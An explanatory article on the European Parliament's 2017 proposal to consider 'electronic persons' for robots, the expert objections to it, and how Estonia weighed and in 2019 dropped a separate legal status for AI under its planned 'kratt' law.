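# Estonia's Kratt legal work and the European debate on electronic personhood

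## The European Parliament's 2017 proposal for "electronic persons"

Electronic personhood is a proposed legal status under which a machine would itself owe compensation for the damage it causes. The European Parliament brought the idea into European politics in February 2017, when it asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider making the most advanced autonomous robots "electronic persons". The same year, a report commissioned by Estonia's government included, as one option, a status between thing and person for "robot-agents", and Estonians began to discuss a single law on AI, the "kratt act". A kratt is a servant creature in Estonian folklore, and Estonians now use the word in everyday speech for an AI application. By 2019 Estonia had dropped both the separate status and the single law, and EU lawmakers later also placed liability on people and companies. The practical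 question throughout is whether a person injured by an AI system can get compensation without the law treating the system as a person.

### Legal persons and kinds of liability

A legal person is anyone or anything the law treats as a holder of rights and duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. The ability to hold rights and duties (legal capacity) is separate from the ability to make valid legal transactions oneself (capacity to act). For example, a small child can inherit a house, but only a parent or guardian can sell it on the child's behalf.

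A company can own property, owe money and appear in court, but it can decide and act only through people. Directors sign its contracts and employees drive its vans, and the law treats what they do in those roles as the company's own acts, which lawyers call attribution. Legal personality gives creditors a named debtor with its own assets, and it usually protects the shareholders' private wealth from the company's debts.

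Suppose a delivery firm's robot knocks over a pedestrian on a city pavement and breaks her wrist. The robot is not a legal person, so she has to claim from somebody else. Under fault liability, she can claim from anyone whose careless or intentional conduct caused the injury, such as the firm if its staff sent the robot out with brakes they knew were worn. Under product liability, the manufacturer pays for damage caused by a defective product, and she need not prove that anyone was careless. The 1985 EU directive in force in 2017, which now has a successor, required her to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Under strict liability, whoever controls a risk pays for the damage it causes, even if they are not at fault, as keepers of cars do in many European countries. She would have to prove only that the robot's operation caused her injury.

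Product liability is often called strict liability too, because the producer's fault does not matter. COMECE, the body that represents the EU's Catholic bishops, uses the term this way in a comment on the resolution. Product liability is still much narrower than the rule for cars, because it requires proof of a defect.

### The problem Parliament saw

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robots and AI in January 2015. The group met ten times between May 2015 and September 2016, according to *New laws needed for robots* (Mańko, 2017), a note from Parliament's research service. Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg Social Democrat, chaired the group and also became the rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting Parliament's text. In an interview with Weng (2016), *A European perspective on robot law*, she credited RoboLaw, a Commission-funded research project, with laying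 the cornerstone of this work.

The group worried most about machines that learn. Suppose the delivery robot left the factory in good order and the firm maintained it properly. Over months of deliveries, it learned to squeeze past people waiting at a bus stop, where it hit the pedestrian. Nobody was careless, and the manufacturer can argue that the robot had no defect when it went on sale.

In its 2017 resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, which came out of this work, the European Parliament accepted that existing law covers damage that a particular human could have foreseen and avoided. It argued that the law would fail once robots made autonomous decisions, because the traditional rules "would not make it possible to identify the party responsible for providing compensation". Parliament was claiming that there would be a liability gap, where an AI system causes damage and no person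 has to pay under existing rules. It saw a similar difficulty in contract law with machines that choose their counterparties, negotiate terms and conclude agreements.

The argument is weaker than its wording suggests, because Parliament conceded in the same recitals that the law could hold manufacturers, operators, owners or users strictly liable for what a robot does. If the delivery firm has to pay for any injury its robot causes, the pedestrian does not need to trace the robot's decision back to a human mistake. So the gap, if it exists, arises where the law relies on fault or a defect, and a legislature could close it by extending strict liability. Parliament also did not cite any accident whose victim had gone uncompensated. It was predicting a problem, largely with machines that were not yet on the market.

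Delvaux's case for a new status was tentative. In July 2016 she raised the question with Weng: "Should the owner still be liable for damage caused by his smart robot?" She thought an "e-personality" for robots with more advanced, self-learning AI could be one way forward, but only as a second step, after rules for self-driving cars and drones. She gave the same order of priorities in EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots*, an interview from the day of the committee vote in January 2017, where she compared a limited e-personality, "at least where compensation is concerned", to the status companies already have and added that it was "not for tomorrow". In a later interview, Leaders League's *There is no way a robot should be treated like a human*, she named the Pisa law professor Bertolini and the Paris lawyer Alain Bensoussan among the experts who had proposed such a status.

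This case does not depend on robots having feelings or moral rights, and Delvaux denied that they have either. But it mixes two aims, giving the victim somebody to claim from and sparing people from paying for conduct they could not control. The second aim is plain in Delvaux's question about the owner. Only the first helps the pedestrian, and the second may work against her.

### The options in paragraph 59

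In paragraph 59 of the resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions" when assessing the impact of a future law, but did not ask it to create electronic persons. Parliament gave six examples of such solutions.

Point (a) is compulsory insurance for certain categories of robot, modelled on car insurance. The producer or owner of the delivery robot would have to buy cover, and the insurer would pay the pedestrian. Parliament noted that motor insurance covers human acts and failures, whereas robot insurance would have to take account of every potentially responsible party in the chain.

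Point (b) is a compensation fund, which would pay when no insurance covered the damage. Under point (d), there could be one fund for all smart autonomous robots or a separate fund for each category, and contributors could pay either once, when a robot goes on the market, or at intervals during its lifetime.

As an incentive, point (c) would allow limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributed to a fund or joined in taking out insurance. But in paragraph 52 Parliament insisted that, except for damage to property, no future law should restrict the damages a victim can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. Together, the two passages suggest that a cap could apply to a pedestrian's claim for a broken phone but not to her claim for an injured wrist.

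Under point (e), each robot would carry an individual registration number, and an EU register would link that number to the robot's fund. The pedestrian could look up who had paid into the fund and what limits applied to claims for property damage.

The last option, point (f), is to create a specific legal status "in the long run", so that "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" could become electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal independently with third parties, which would cover the contract cases.

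Point (f) depends heavily on the points before it. A robot has no money unless humans provide it, so if the pedestrian won a judgment against the delivery robot, they could collect only what its insurance or fund would pay. Insurance and a fund could pay the pedestrian even without point (f).

Parliament also stated in paragraph 56 that, at least for now, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot". The liability of those responsible should reflect how detailed their instructions to the robot had been and how autonomous it was. For the near term, Parliament asked the Commission to evaluate two models. Strict liability would require proof only of damage and causation. The "risk management approach" would put liability on whoever was able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects, whether or not they had been negligent. For the delivery robot, that might well be the firm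 that picks its routes and sets its top speed.

The annex to the resolution sets out what the requested law should contain, including registration, compulsory insurance and a supplementary fund. It omits electronic personality.

### From the draft to the vote

*Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*, dated 31 May 2016 (Delvaux, 2016), proposed a bolder version of the idea than the text members later adopted.

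| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basis of liability | Strict liability as the rule | Commission to evaluate strict liability against risk management |
| Effect of a robot's greater autonomy | Less responsibility for other parties | More responsibility for the robot's trainer |
| Uses of the compensation fund | Compensation, plus investments, donations and payments to robots for their services | Compensation only |
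| Status in the last option | Electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations" | Electronic persons liable for damage, "in the long run" |
| Responsibility for now | No equivalent statement | Must lie with a human |

The change on autonomy matters most for compensation. Under the draft, the more the delivery robot had learned for itself, the less its makers and users would have owed, and an electronic person would have been a natural way to cover the rest. The adopted text shifts responsibility back towards the people who train the robot. The change to the fund removed the idea of a robot with its own earnings. It also left a sentence incomplete, because adopted point (b) still states that the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation but no longer has the "but also" clause.

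Much of the softening happened in committee. The Legal Affairs Committee approved the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to Robohub's *EU needs to take the lead on regulating robots and artificial intelligence* (2017). The draft had declared the ordinary liability rules insufficient for autonomous robots. The committee's version, Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), left open whether they were sufficient. The qualification about the long term was also there by then, since Genethique's *European Parliament*, a hostile commentary on the committee vote, quoted it. *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), a Robohub op-ed, regretted that most coverage of the vote had led with "personhood".

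The European Parliament debated the report in plenary on 15 February, and the multilingual transcript is published as *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017). Gilles Lebreton, of the French far right, objected that electronic personality would relieve manufacturers and users of all responsibility. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who later became prime minister, opposed both electronic personality and strict liability, arguing that people cannot be active users of robots if all responsibility shifts to the robots or their manufacturers. Jiří Pospíšil, a Czech conservative, thought creating a new kind of person would break too radically with a legal tradition dating back to Roman law. Jan Philipp Albrecht, a German Green, supported the report as a first step but wanted a human or a company behind every decision a robot makes, with no gaps in liability.

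Delvaux replied that her report asked the Commission to study the implications of legal personality for robots and did not call for granting it. She was surprised that a parliament would refuse to debate ideas scholars were already discussing. Several members urged colleagues to vote for amendments against the special status, but point (f) remained in the text.

Parliament adopted the resolution on 16 February 2017, but sources give two different counts of the vote. Parliament's procedure summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. Its press release, which appeared in English in EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), gives 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, as does a news report, Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. The second count is better supported because it comes from the announcement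 of the result, though the news report may simply have repeated the press release. On either count, the majority was more than three to one. Delvaux was still disappointed, because amendments had removed other parts of her text, including the passage on a basic income.

### Why it bound nobody, and what the Commission did

The resolution was a request to the Commission, which in most fields is the only body that can propose EU legislation. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets Parliament ask for a proposal, and the Commission may refuse if it gives its reasons. Even if the Commission had agreed, Parliament and the member states' governments would still have had to negotiate and pass a directive. The vote therefore did not change who had to compensate people injured by robots.

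Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, gave the Commission's first answer during the plenary debate. He told members that EU rules on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and that the Commission was evaluating the product liability directive and consulting on liability for autonomous systems. He wanted wider consultation and deeper analysis before deciding whether new laws were needed. He did not mention electronic persons in either of his two speeches.

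The Commission gave a fuller reply on 16 May 2017. The National Law Review reported that the Commission announced work on the EU's product safety and product liability rules, plans for certifying and insuring self-driving cars, and research funding. These measures were for manufacturers and insurers, and were close to the more conventional items on Parliament's list.

The directive on robotics did not follow. In April 2018, after 162 experts signed an open letter to the Commission opposing legal status for robots, Delvaux repeated that Parliament had only asked for an analysis, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. A month later, the Commission official Roberto Viola told MEPs that his department planned no AI legislation before the Commission's term ended in autumn 2019, according to Agence Europe's *Roberto Viola defends Commission's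 strategy on artificial intelligence to MEPs*.

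## What experts objected to, and how defenders answered

The objections began before Parliament voted. In 2016 its Legal Affairs Committee commissioned a study of Delvaux's draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, Nevejans (2016) advised the committee to drop electronic personhood, which she called "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". The legal news service Out-Law later pointed out that members kept the clause anyway.

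### The 2016 study

Nevejans argued that a company is nothing without the humans who act for it. If a human also acted for the robot, legal personhood would be an elaborate mechanism that only led back to that human. If nobody did, the robot would have to take part in legal life alone, and she thought no machine could do that, then or for a long time to come.

The first half of the dilemma is less conclusive than it looks. Companies also have humans behind them, and they are still useful, partly because they limit their shareholders' liability. A robot person with a human manager could limit its owner's liability in the same way. That would serve a purpose, though it might well be bad for the people the robot injures.

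She also expected the status to bring rights with it, which raised questions such as whether a robot could refuse to cross dangerous ground, or a care robot could demand a salary before looking after an elderly person. Delvaux's draft was open to this objection because it mentioned rights for electronic persons. The objection has much less force against the adopted text, which no longer mentions them.

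Nevejans's practical advice has held up better. She thought insurance, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would help victims far more than legal personality for robots. She wanted lawmakers to replace "robots' liability" with "vicarious liability for the robot(s)" to make clear that someone other than the robot would be liable. A designer or producer would be liable for an error in the robot's algorithm, a programmer for an application added to open-source software, and a user or owner for damage the robot did in use or while still learning. If several shops had hired the same self-learning robot and nobody could tell which had taught it the harmful behaviour, the rental company would pay unless there was evidence that someone else was responsible.

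She also warned against a special regime only for autonomous robots. The parties would argue over which regime applied, and a case might have to begin with an expert examining the machine's abilities, which would take time and money. A status reserved for "the most sophisticated" robots would raise the same problems.

Nevejans rejected electronic personhood but agreed with part of Parliament's criticism of existing law. She accepted that the law might fit badly where nobody could trace the damage to a human error, and that whole areas of liability law might need rethinking.

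### The open letter of April 2018

In spring 2018 the Commission was drafting its first AI strategy. Nevejans feared the strategy would include a legal personality for robots, so she wrote an open letter against the idea. Her call for signatures, posted by the technology fair SIDO Lyon (2018), mentions more than 100 signatories. By 11 April there were 156, from 14 countries, according to Delcker's *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’* (2018). UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?*, which printed the whole letter, gives 220, and RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) gives 257 for 8 June. Cuddy's *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (2018) reported that the signatories worked in robotics, AI, law, medical science and ethics.

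They began by disputing Parliament's premise. Supporters of the new status, they wrote, wrongly assumed that nobody could prove who was liable for damage by a self-learning robot. The assumption rested on "an overvaluation of the actual capabilities of even the most advanced robots", in the English wording quoted in The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*, and on a picture of robots taken from films and sensational press announcements. This was a fair point about the machines of 2018, but it weakens as machines improve. Strict liability for makers or operators, which Parliament had accepted as possible, would work however capable the robot was.

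The signatories then considered three existing legal forms on which lawmakers might model the status, and rejected each of them.

Giving robots the status of a natural person, meaning a human being, was the easiest option to dismiss. A robot with that status would hold human rights, such as those to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship. These would conflict with the rights of humans and contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. According to Agence Europe, Delvaux replied that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights. She was right about the text, so the objection did not apply to what Parliament had proposed.

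The company was a more serious model, because defenders of electronic personhood relied on it. The signatories objected that a company has humans who represent and direct it, whereas a robot does not. This is in tension with their opening argument. If there is always someone close enough to the robot to bear liability, a legislature could presumably appoint such a person to represent it. Delvaux told Delcker that she had something like this in mind, a machine "with a human backing it". The objection works only against a robot that truly acts alone, and the signatories doubted that such robots existed.

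The last model the signatories considered was the trust, best known from English law, in which a trustee holds and manages property for someone else's benefit. A trustee might manage money set aside for a robot's victims. The signatories objected that trusts are complex, require specialised skills and would not settle who is liable, and that a human trustee would still have to be responsible in the last resort. A human trustee who pays out of a fund is hardly a drawback for an injured pedestrian, but such a fund can exist without making the robot a legal person.

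Nevejans was blunter in the press, telling Delcker, "By adopting legal personhood, we are going to erase the responsibility of manufacturers." Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield who had signed the open letter, called the idea a "slimy way" for manufacturers to escape responsibility. Delcker found that some manufacturers were among those pushing for the change. Delvaux, still tentative, acknowledged that Parliament might eventually decide electronic personality was a bad idea.

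Lawyers at Utrecht University discussed the letter at a seminar in May 2018 and raised two more objections. Sybe de Vries doubted that the EU had the power to create a new kind of person in civil law, which is largely a matter for the member states. Others questioned Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out free of external control. RENFORCE Blog noted that the Game of Life, a simple computer simulation in which cells live or die by fixed rules, could be said to take decisions too. The blog's contributor signed the letter after the seminar, having concluded that Parliament should have studied the matter much more thoroughly and drafted the clause more cautiously.

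A month before the letter became public, the Commission's own ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, had taken a related position without mentioning electronic persons. Their *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) argued that only humans are autonomous in the ethical sense, because only humans choose the norms they live by. It concluded that moral responsibility, in which it expressly included the duty to compensate damage, "cannot be allocated or shifted to 'autonomous' technology". The argument is strong for blame but weaker for compensation, because courts routinely order companies to pay damages even though companies do not choose their norms in that sense either. The group also had the opposite worry, that people might end up as "crumple zones", placed near a machine merely to absorb liability for it, and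 it urged governments to clarify who is liable for the damage such systems cause.

### Who pays when the robot cannot

In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised the objection that bears most directly on victims. They accepted that a legislature could make a machine a legal person, since legal personality is a fiction that lawmakers may grant to whatever they like. But they opposed doing so because of the problems they expected when somebody tried to enforce a claim.

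The experts feared, first of all, that people would use robot persons to avoid liability. A business could hand a risky activity to a robot, and the robot would owe the damages. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company and reach the people behind it, but they rarely do. Bryson and her colleagues cited the International Tin Council, an organisation through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. When the price of tin collapsed, the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states in the English courts, but failed because the council was a separate legal person.

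A robot could be worse still, because there might be no human directing it whom a court could reach. Lawmakers could require its creators to put money in an account, but the account could later be emptied. When a human debtor has nothing left, the law can hold them accountable in other ways, from an apology to prison, but these mean little to a robot. The three authors did not rule out that very careful planning could solve these problems, but they saw no moral need to take the risk.

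Suppose a delivery robot is an electronic person with €50,000 in its account. It swerves into a cyclist, who can never work again, and a court values her losses at €400,000. How much of that she receives depends on who owes it and on the insurance.

| Who is liable | Insurance | Cyclist receives | Cyclist's shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot alone | None | €50,000 | €350,000 |
| Robot alone | Up to €200,000 | €250,000 | €150,000 |
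| Robot alone | Full | €400,000 | None |
| Delivery firm, solvent | None | €400,000 | None |
| Delivery firm, solvent | Full | €400,000 | None |

Without insurance, the cyclist bears seven-eighths of the damage herself, while the firm that profits from the robot loses at most what it paid into the account. With full insurance she loses nothing, but the robot's legal personality adds nothing to her compensation, because the insurer would pay the same €400,000 on a policy in the firm's name. The status might spare her from working out whether to sue the manufacturer, the software supplier or the firm, but so would a rule making the firm strictly liable.

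The shortfall arises because the robot is the only debtor. If the cyclist could also claim the missing €350,000 from the firm, the robot's legal status would not harm her, but it would also no longer protect the firm, which was part of its appeal. A human or corporate debtor may also be unable to pay in full. A delivery firm with only €50,000 would leave her just as badly off as she would be with the robot as debtor, which is the reason for making insurance compulsory whoever is liable.

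### The functional defence

Defenders reasonably answer the objection that robots lack minds by pointing out that companies lack them too. The idea of an artificial person goes back to the 13th century, when Pope Innocent IV granted monasteries that status without anyone needing to believe that a monastery could think. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, told Delcker that robots should have some sort of personality "like companies have", which would not make them conscious or able to marry. On this view, arguments from dignity and consciousness show that a robot cannot deserve blame or human rights, but they don't settle whether it could hold money and owe compensation.

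Legal personality can also be granted in part. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations was a legal person able to bring international claims, but that this did not make it a state or give it a state's rights and duties. Bryson and her colleagues cited this opinion themselves and agreed that legal personality is divisible. A legislature could therefore give a robot just one duty or one power.

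Gunther Teubner, a German legal theorist, has made the fullest case for such gradations. He argues that people personify a non-human counterpart to cope with uncertainty about what it will do, and he sees no compelling reason to reserve action for humans and organisations. *Does Future Society Need Legal Personhood for Robots and AI?* reproduces some of his distinctions, which run from mere interests through partial rights to full rights, and from limited to full capacity to act. For example, the law could let a purchasing program conclude contracts that bind its owner without letting the program own anything. Such a status might help with the contract cases that worried Parliament, and it would not affect the cyclist's claim against the delivery firm.

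Andrea Bertolini, the Pisa professor whom Delvaux had named as a supporter, treats personality as a purely functional question. He argues that lawyers should ask, for one class of machine at a time, whether it would simplify legal relations. The case for the status would be strongest for a machine with many contributors, because a victim could claim from one entity with its own fund and leave the contributors to divide the bill among themselves. Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) warned that under ordinary liability, makers of devices with less-than-optimal algorithms could bear the full cost of the devices' accidents, which would make fair competition hard to maintain.

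This is a serious defence, but it shows only that personality is possible and sometimes convenient, not that compensation requires it. A legislature can also simplify a claim by requiring one existing company to pay first. The danger of abuse also exists without robot persons. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that US company law already allows software to run a limited liability company with no continuing human involvement, though it is unclear whether courts would agree. If he is right, a business could give each robot its own company with little money in it, and lawmakers would need insurance or capital rules to protect victims even if they never created an electronic person.

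More recent scholarship covers AI systems in general, not only robots, but the disagreement is much the same. *Beyond Personhood* (Baeyaert, 2025) treats legal personhood as a flexible device that has long served practical ends, and considers functionalist and hybrid models for AI. Other scholars distinguish "singularist" theories, in which personhood is a single status that an entity either has or lacks, from "clustered" theories, in which it is a bundle that lawmakers can divide. Teubner's and Bertolini's proposals make sense only on the clustered view. A sceptic can accept the clustered view and still ask what a partial status would achieve that a duty on the operator would not.

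Idaho became the first US state to forbid personhood for AI, in a law that also denies it to animals, inanimate objects and the environment. Utah passed a similar ban in 2024. These laws rule out even the narrow status that a functional argument might support. Elsewhere, judges seem unlikely to grant AI systems personhood on their own initiative, so any status would probably have to come from a legislature.

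### The Commission's Expert Group

The Commission had meanwhile asked a panel of outside experts, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whether existing liability rules could cope with AI. Its report, *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), appeared on 21 November 2019, some months after Estonia's taskforce had rejected a separate status. The experts agreed with Parliament that there was a problem to solve. They thought existing law gave victims basic protection, but that some would struggle to obtain compensation because of how the new technologies work.

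They nevertheless found legal personality unnecessary, because the law can and should attribute the harm to existing persons or bodies. They also saw a difficulty in that an electronic person would need its own funds before victims could collect anything from it, as the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2020) explains. Those funds would in effect cap liability, like the €50,000 in the delivery robot's account, and the experts expected claimants to respond by pursuing the people behind the machine.

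The experts preferred to distribute liability among people and companies according to the risk they control. Whoever operates a technology that exposes others to an increased risk, such as an AI-driven robot in a public space, should be strictly liable for the damage it causes. The delivery firm would therefore owe the cyclist the full €400,000. Users of less risky systems would be liable for carelessness in choosing, running or maintaining them. A user who hands a task to an autonomous system should be no less accountable than one who hands it to a human helper, a point that the industry association Eurosmart's *Experts’ report on AI* highlights. Manufacturers would be liable for defects, even those caused by changes made after the sale, such as a faulty software update, as long as they controlled the changes.

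SCL's *Liability for AI*, a summary for technology lawyers, lists further recommendations, including compulsory insurance for situations of increased risk, easier proof for victims whom the technology puts at an unreasonable disadvantage, and logging where appropriate. If a firm failed to record what its robot did, or refused reasonable access to the records, the burden of proof would shift away from the victim. This answers much of Parliament's worry about opaque machines, because missing evidence would count against the company that could have kept it.

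Bertolini and Episcopo, in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the "radical exclusion of electronic personhood". They also thought that the line between high-risk and low-risk applications would create legal uncertainty, that the expert group relied too much on rules of evidence, and that it left the relationship between producers' and operators' liability unclear. These other criticisms matter more for the cyclist than the one about personhood, because if she cannot tell whether the delivery robot counts as high-risk, she does not know whether she has to prove fault.

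Dirk Staudenmayer, the Commission official in charge of contract law, told Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee on 9 January 2020 that the experts' report was not the Commission's official position and that the Commission did not yet have one, according to Eurosmart's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

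## How Estonia considered a legal status for robots and rejected it, 2017 to 2019

In 2017, Estonian officials took the idea of a separate legal status for AI seriously enough to have lawyers work out what a limited status would allow a robot to do. Two years later, Estonia's taskforce rejected the idea.

The kratt, which gave AI its Estonian name, is a creature built from hay or old household items, according to Invest in Estonia's *AI and the Kratt momentum*. A translator's note in Pilving and Mikiver's *A Kratt as an Administrative Body* (2020) says it comes to life once the devil receives three drops of blood. Nyman-Metcalf adds in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that a kratt could help people but that they still had to watch it.

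### From self-driving cars to robots in general

The legal question began with cars, when the Government Office commissioned a study on introducing vehicles at SAE levels 4 and 5, which need no human ready to take over. The final report is dated 15 October 2017. Pihlakas (2018) collected its main passages on liability in *Vastutuse omistamise tehnoloogiate teemaga seonduvad väljavõtted “kratiseaduse” raportist*.

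The report argued that existing law left the drivers of self-driving cars unprotected because it held them responsible even while the technology had full control. To avoid a new law for every new machine, the report proposed rules for intelligent robots in general. Marten Kaevats, the government's digital adviser, gave the same reasoning in Emerging Europe's *Estonia Proposes Bill of Rights and Responsibilities for Robots*, where he called self-driving vehicles "just robots on wheels".

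Lawyers at the firm Triniti probably wrote at least part of the report, but its authorship is not entirely clear. Bloomberg's *Skype's Homeland Grapples With Dilemma of Robot as Legal Person* names Triniti as the firm that prepared a legal analysis for the economy ministry. Maarja Rannama of the Estonian ICT Cluster, an industry group, credited the legal team of an expert group on autonomous vehicles.

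Estonia already had a law for one kind of robot. In June 2017 its parliament allowed delivery robots to travel without human assistants at up to 6 kilometres per hour. The user must have liability insurance, and the robot must carry the user's contact details. A pedestrian hit by one can therefore find out whom to claim from, although the robot has no legal status.

### The four scenarios

The government received four scenarios. In the most ambitious, an owner could register an intelligent robot as a robot-agent, giving it limited legal capacity, limited capacity to act, or both. The law would treat a robot-agent as neither an object nor a person, but would apply the rules for one or the other as needed. An unregistered robot would remain an object, and its keeper could be strictly liable for it as a source of increased danger.

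In a more cautious scenario, all robots would legally remain things, with special rules where necessary, much as Estonian law treats animals. The owner could still consent to a transaction through the robot, so an order placed by a delivery firm's robot could bind the firm.

Under a more restrictive scenario, Estonia would pass a robotics act that defined intelligent robots and set out the rights, duties and liability of their makers and keepers. Robots would have no legal capacity and could not declare their keepers' intentions. The narrowest scenario changed the law only for motor vehicles.

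None of this amounted to the electronic person of paragraph 59. The paper expressly declined to analyse a new kind of person and considered only whether a robot could sometimes be an agent, acting on behalf of a human or a company. It argued that personhood for robots was neither necessary nor sensible, then or in the foreseeable future. However intelligent a robot was, it carried out a task that its maker or keeper had set, so it legally represented somebody else.

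The line between agency and personhood is less clear than the proposal suggested. A robot that can only conclude contracts for its owner has no rights or duties of its own, but one with even limited legal capacity could hold some in its own name. On the "clustered" view of personhood, that would make it a partial legal person. The proposal was to give robots limited legal capacity "and/or" capacity to act, which left open whether a robot-agent would have any rights or duties of its own.

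### A robot with pocket money

Under the proposal, the robot's capacity to act would be based on the rules for people who cannot make every transaction alone. The keeper could act as the robot's guardian, except for contracts that the robot had permission to conclude, or could consent to the robot's transactions in advance or approve them later. Under a "pocket money" rule, the keeper could instead give the robot a sum to spend at its own discretion, as parents do with children. In each case, anyone dealing with the robot could check its limits in a real-time register.

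Suppose a delivery firm gives its robot €200 of pocket money and the public register shows this limit. The robot orders a €150 battery. The seller checks the register and sells the battery, and the firm has to pay because the robot acts in the firm's name. The next day the robot orders a €90 set of wheels from another shop. Only €50 is left, so the contract is void unless the firm approves it. If the register still shows €200, the second shop can't tell that the robot has too little left, so it needs to see the remaining balance as well as the original limit.

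This would help businesses that trade with robots and address the contract problem that worried the European Parliament. It would not help a pedestrian with a broken wrist, because the €200 limit applies to what the robot can buy and doesn't affect what anyone owes her.

The robot itself would not be liable. Liability under Estonian tort law, which governs compensation for wrongs outside contracts, depends on whether a person can understand that their act is unlawful. Criminal liability depends on whether they can know society's norms and control their behaviour accordingly. The paper found no reason to attribute either ability to robots in the foreseeable future, since the law would recognise a robot's behaviour only in the interests of its keeper or owner. It offered no scenario in which a robot was liable for damage or crime.

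Victims would claim compensation from people and companies instead. The authors gave the example of a self-driving car that detects another vehicle at a junction and does not stop, because it infers from what it has learned that it has priority. They thought strict liability covered such accidents. A keeper uses the car for their own purposes, so the damage is part of their operating risk, which includes the risk of automation.

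One proposal in the Estonian legal literature was to consider exempting autonomous vehicles from strict liability, because people would not want to answer for a car they could not control. Delvaux had raised a similar worry about owners. The report that proposed robot-agents argued against the exemption because compulsory motor insurance would make the risk acceptable. It predicted that claims against manufacturers would be more difficult, because a victim would have to prove that a defect in a very complex machine had caused the damage. So even with its proposal for robot-agents, the report relied on keepers, manufacturers and insurers for compensation.

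### The headlines and the officials

The report gave robots no liability and reserved the new status for those that their owners had registered, but readers abroad got a different impression. Bloomberg's headline mentioned a "Robot as Legal Person", and Emerging Europe reported that the draft would give "human" liabilities to all bots. IBTimes UK's *Estonia working on legislation to give robots and AI legal status* went on to discuss killer robots and machines that commit crimes.

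The officials were partly responsible for the confusion. Siim Sikkut, who ran the government's IT strategy, spoke to Bloomberg shortly before the report came out. He reportedly saw advantages in putting AI on the same legal level as natural and legal persons, which went well beyond anything the report supported. But the ministry still needed political support, and Bloomberg described the robot-agent only as one proposal under consideration. At the same time, Triniti was warning that giving robots personal rights and responsibilities would go against Europe's "humanist history of law".

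Kaevats's account was closer to the report. He told Emerging Europe that the government intended to give "representative rights to every AI", so that an AI could buy and sell on its owner's behalf. This describes agency, though "every AI" was broader than registered robots. He also announced that the "first full draft of the law" had appeared on 16 October, apparently meaning the report, which is dated the day before and sets out options for the government.

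### How the government changed course

In March 2018 the government still wanted a new law and set up an expert group, the AI taskforce, to prepare it. The bill was to allow "fully autonomous information systems" in all areas of life, according to the Government Office of Estonia's *Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy* (2018). Kaevats explained that an algorithm could be a "black box" even to its creator, which left it unclear who was responsible for its decisions. Later that year, Invest in Estonia said the most discussed proposal was a separate status "similar to companies", and expected a bill to reach parliament by June 2019.

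The Government Office put a legal analysis out to tender in October 2018. Tallinn University of Technology carried it out with the law firm Tehver and Partners between December 2018 and April 2019. According to *Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* (Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe, 2019), the team first looked for problems in existing law, then assessed impacts and future scenarios, and finally turned to the groundwork for a possible bill. The team studied AI across all sectors, compared Estonia with similar countries and checked its ideas against EU law to avoid duplicating it.

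The team found that Estonia did not need a kratt act. Nyman-Metcalf, one of its members, later gave the practical reasons that the issues were too varied for a single law and that much of the technology was not developed enough to regulate meaningfully. These are good reasons against one big law, but they do not show that a narrow legal status for robots that make purchases would have been a mistake.

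Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019) adopted the same conclusion in its May report and also rejected a separate status. Sikkut chaired the taskforce and Kaevats was a member, so two of the officials most associated with the robot-agent took part in dropping it. In June the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, summed up the new position in Palmer's *The Estonian government has an AI* (2019): "Kratts remain a tool that humans use, thus humans are responsible."

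### Testing the taskforce's reasons

According to the taskforce, kratts are human tools, now and in the foreseeable future. They perform tasks set by humans and directly or indirectly express human intentions, even when a human has given them a great deal of apparent freedom.

This follows partly from how the taskforce defined "kratt". It first used the word for all fully automatic systems, including AI that could solve any task as a human would. During the project it narrowed the term to applications that perform a specific function, which are much easier to call tools. That description fit the AI Estonia was using. By May 2019 the public sector had introduced or was testing 16 applications, and none of them made decisions independently.

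But calling a robot a tool does not settle its legal status. The 2017 report also described robots as carrying out tasks set by humans, yet it concluded that a robot could be an agent. A robot that orders the wrong wheels does not express the firm's intention in any ordinary sense, so the firm has to pay only if the law treats the order as the firm's own. The taskforce's conclusion therefore depends on a rule of attribution, which lawmakers can adopt whether or not "tool" is the right word.

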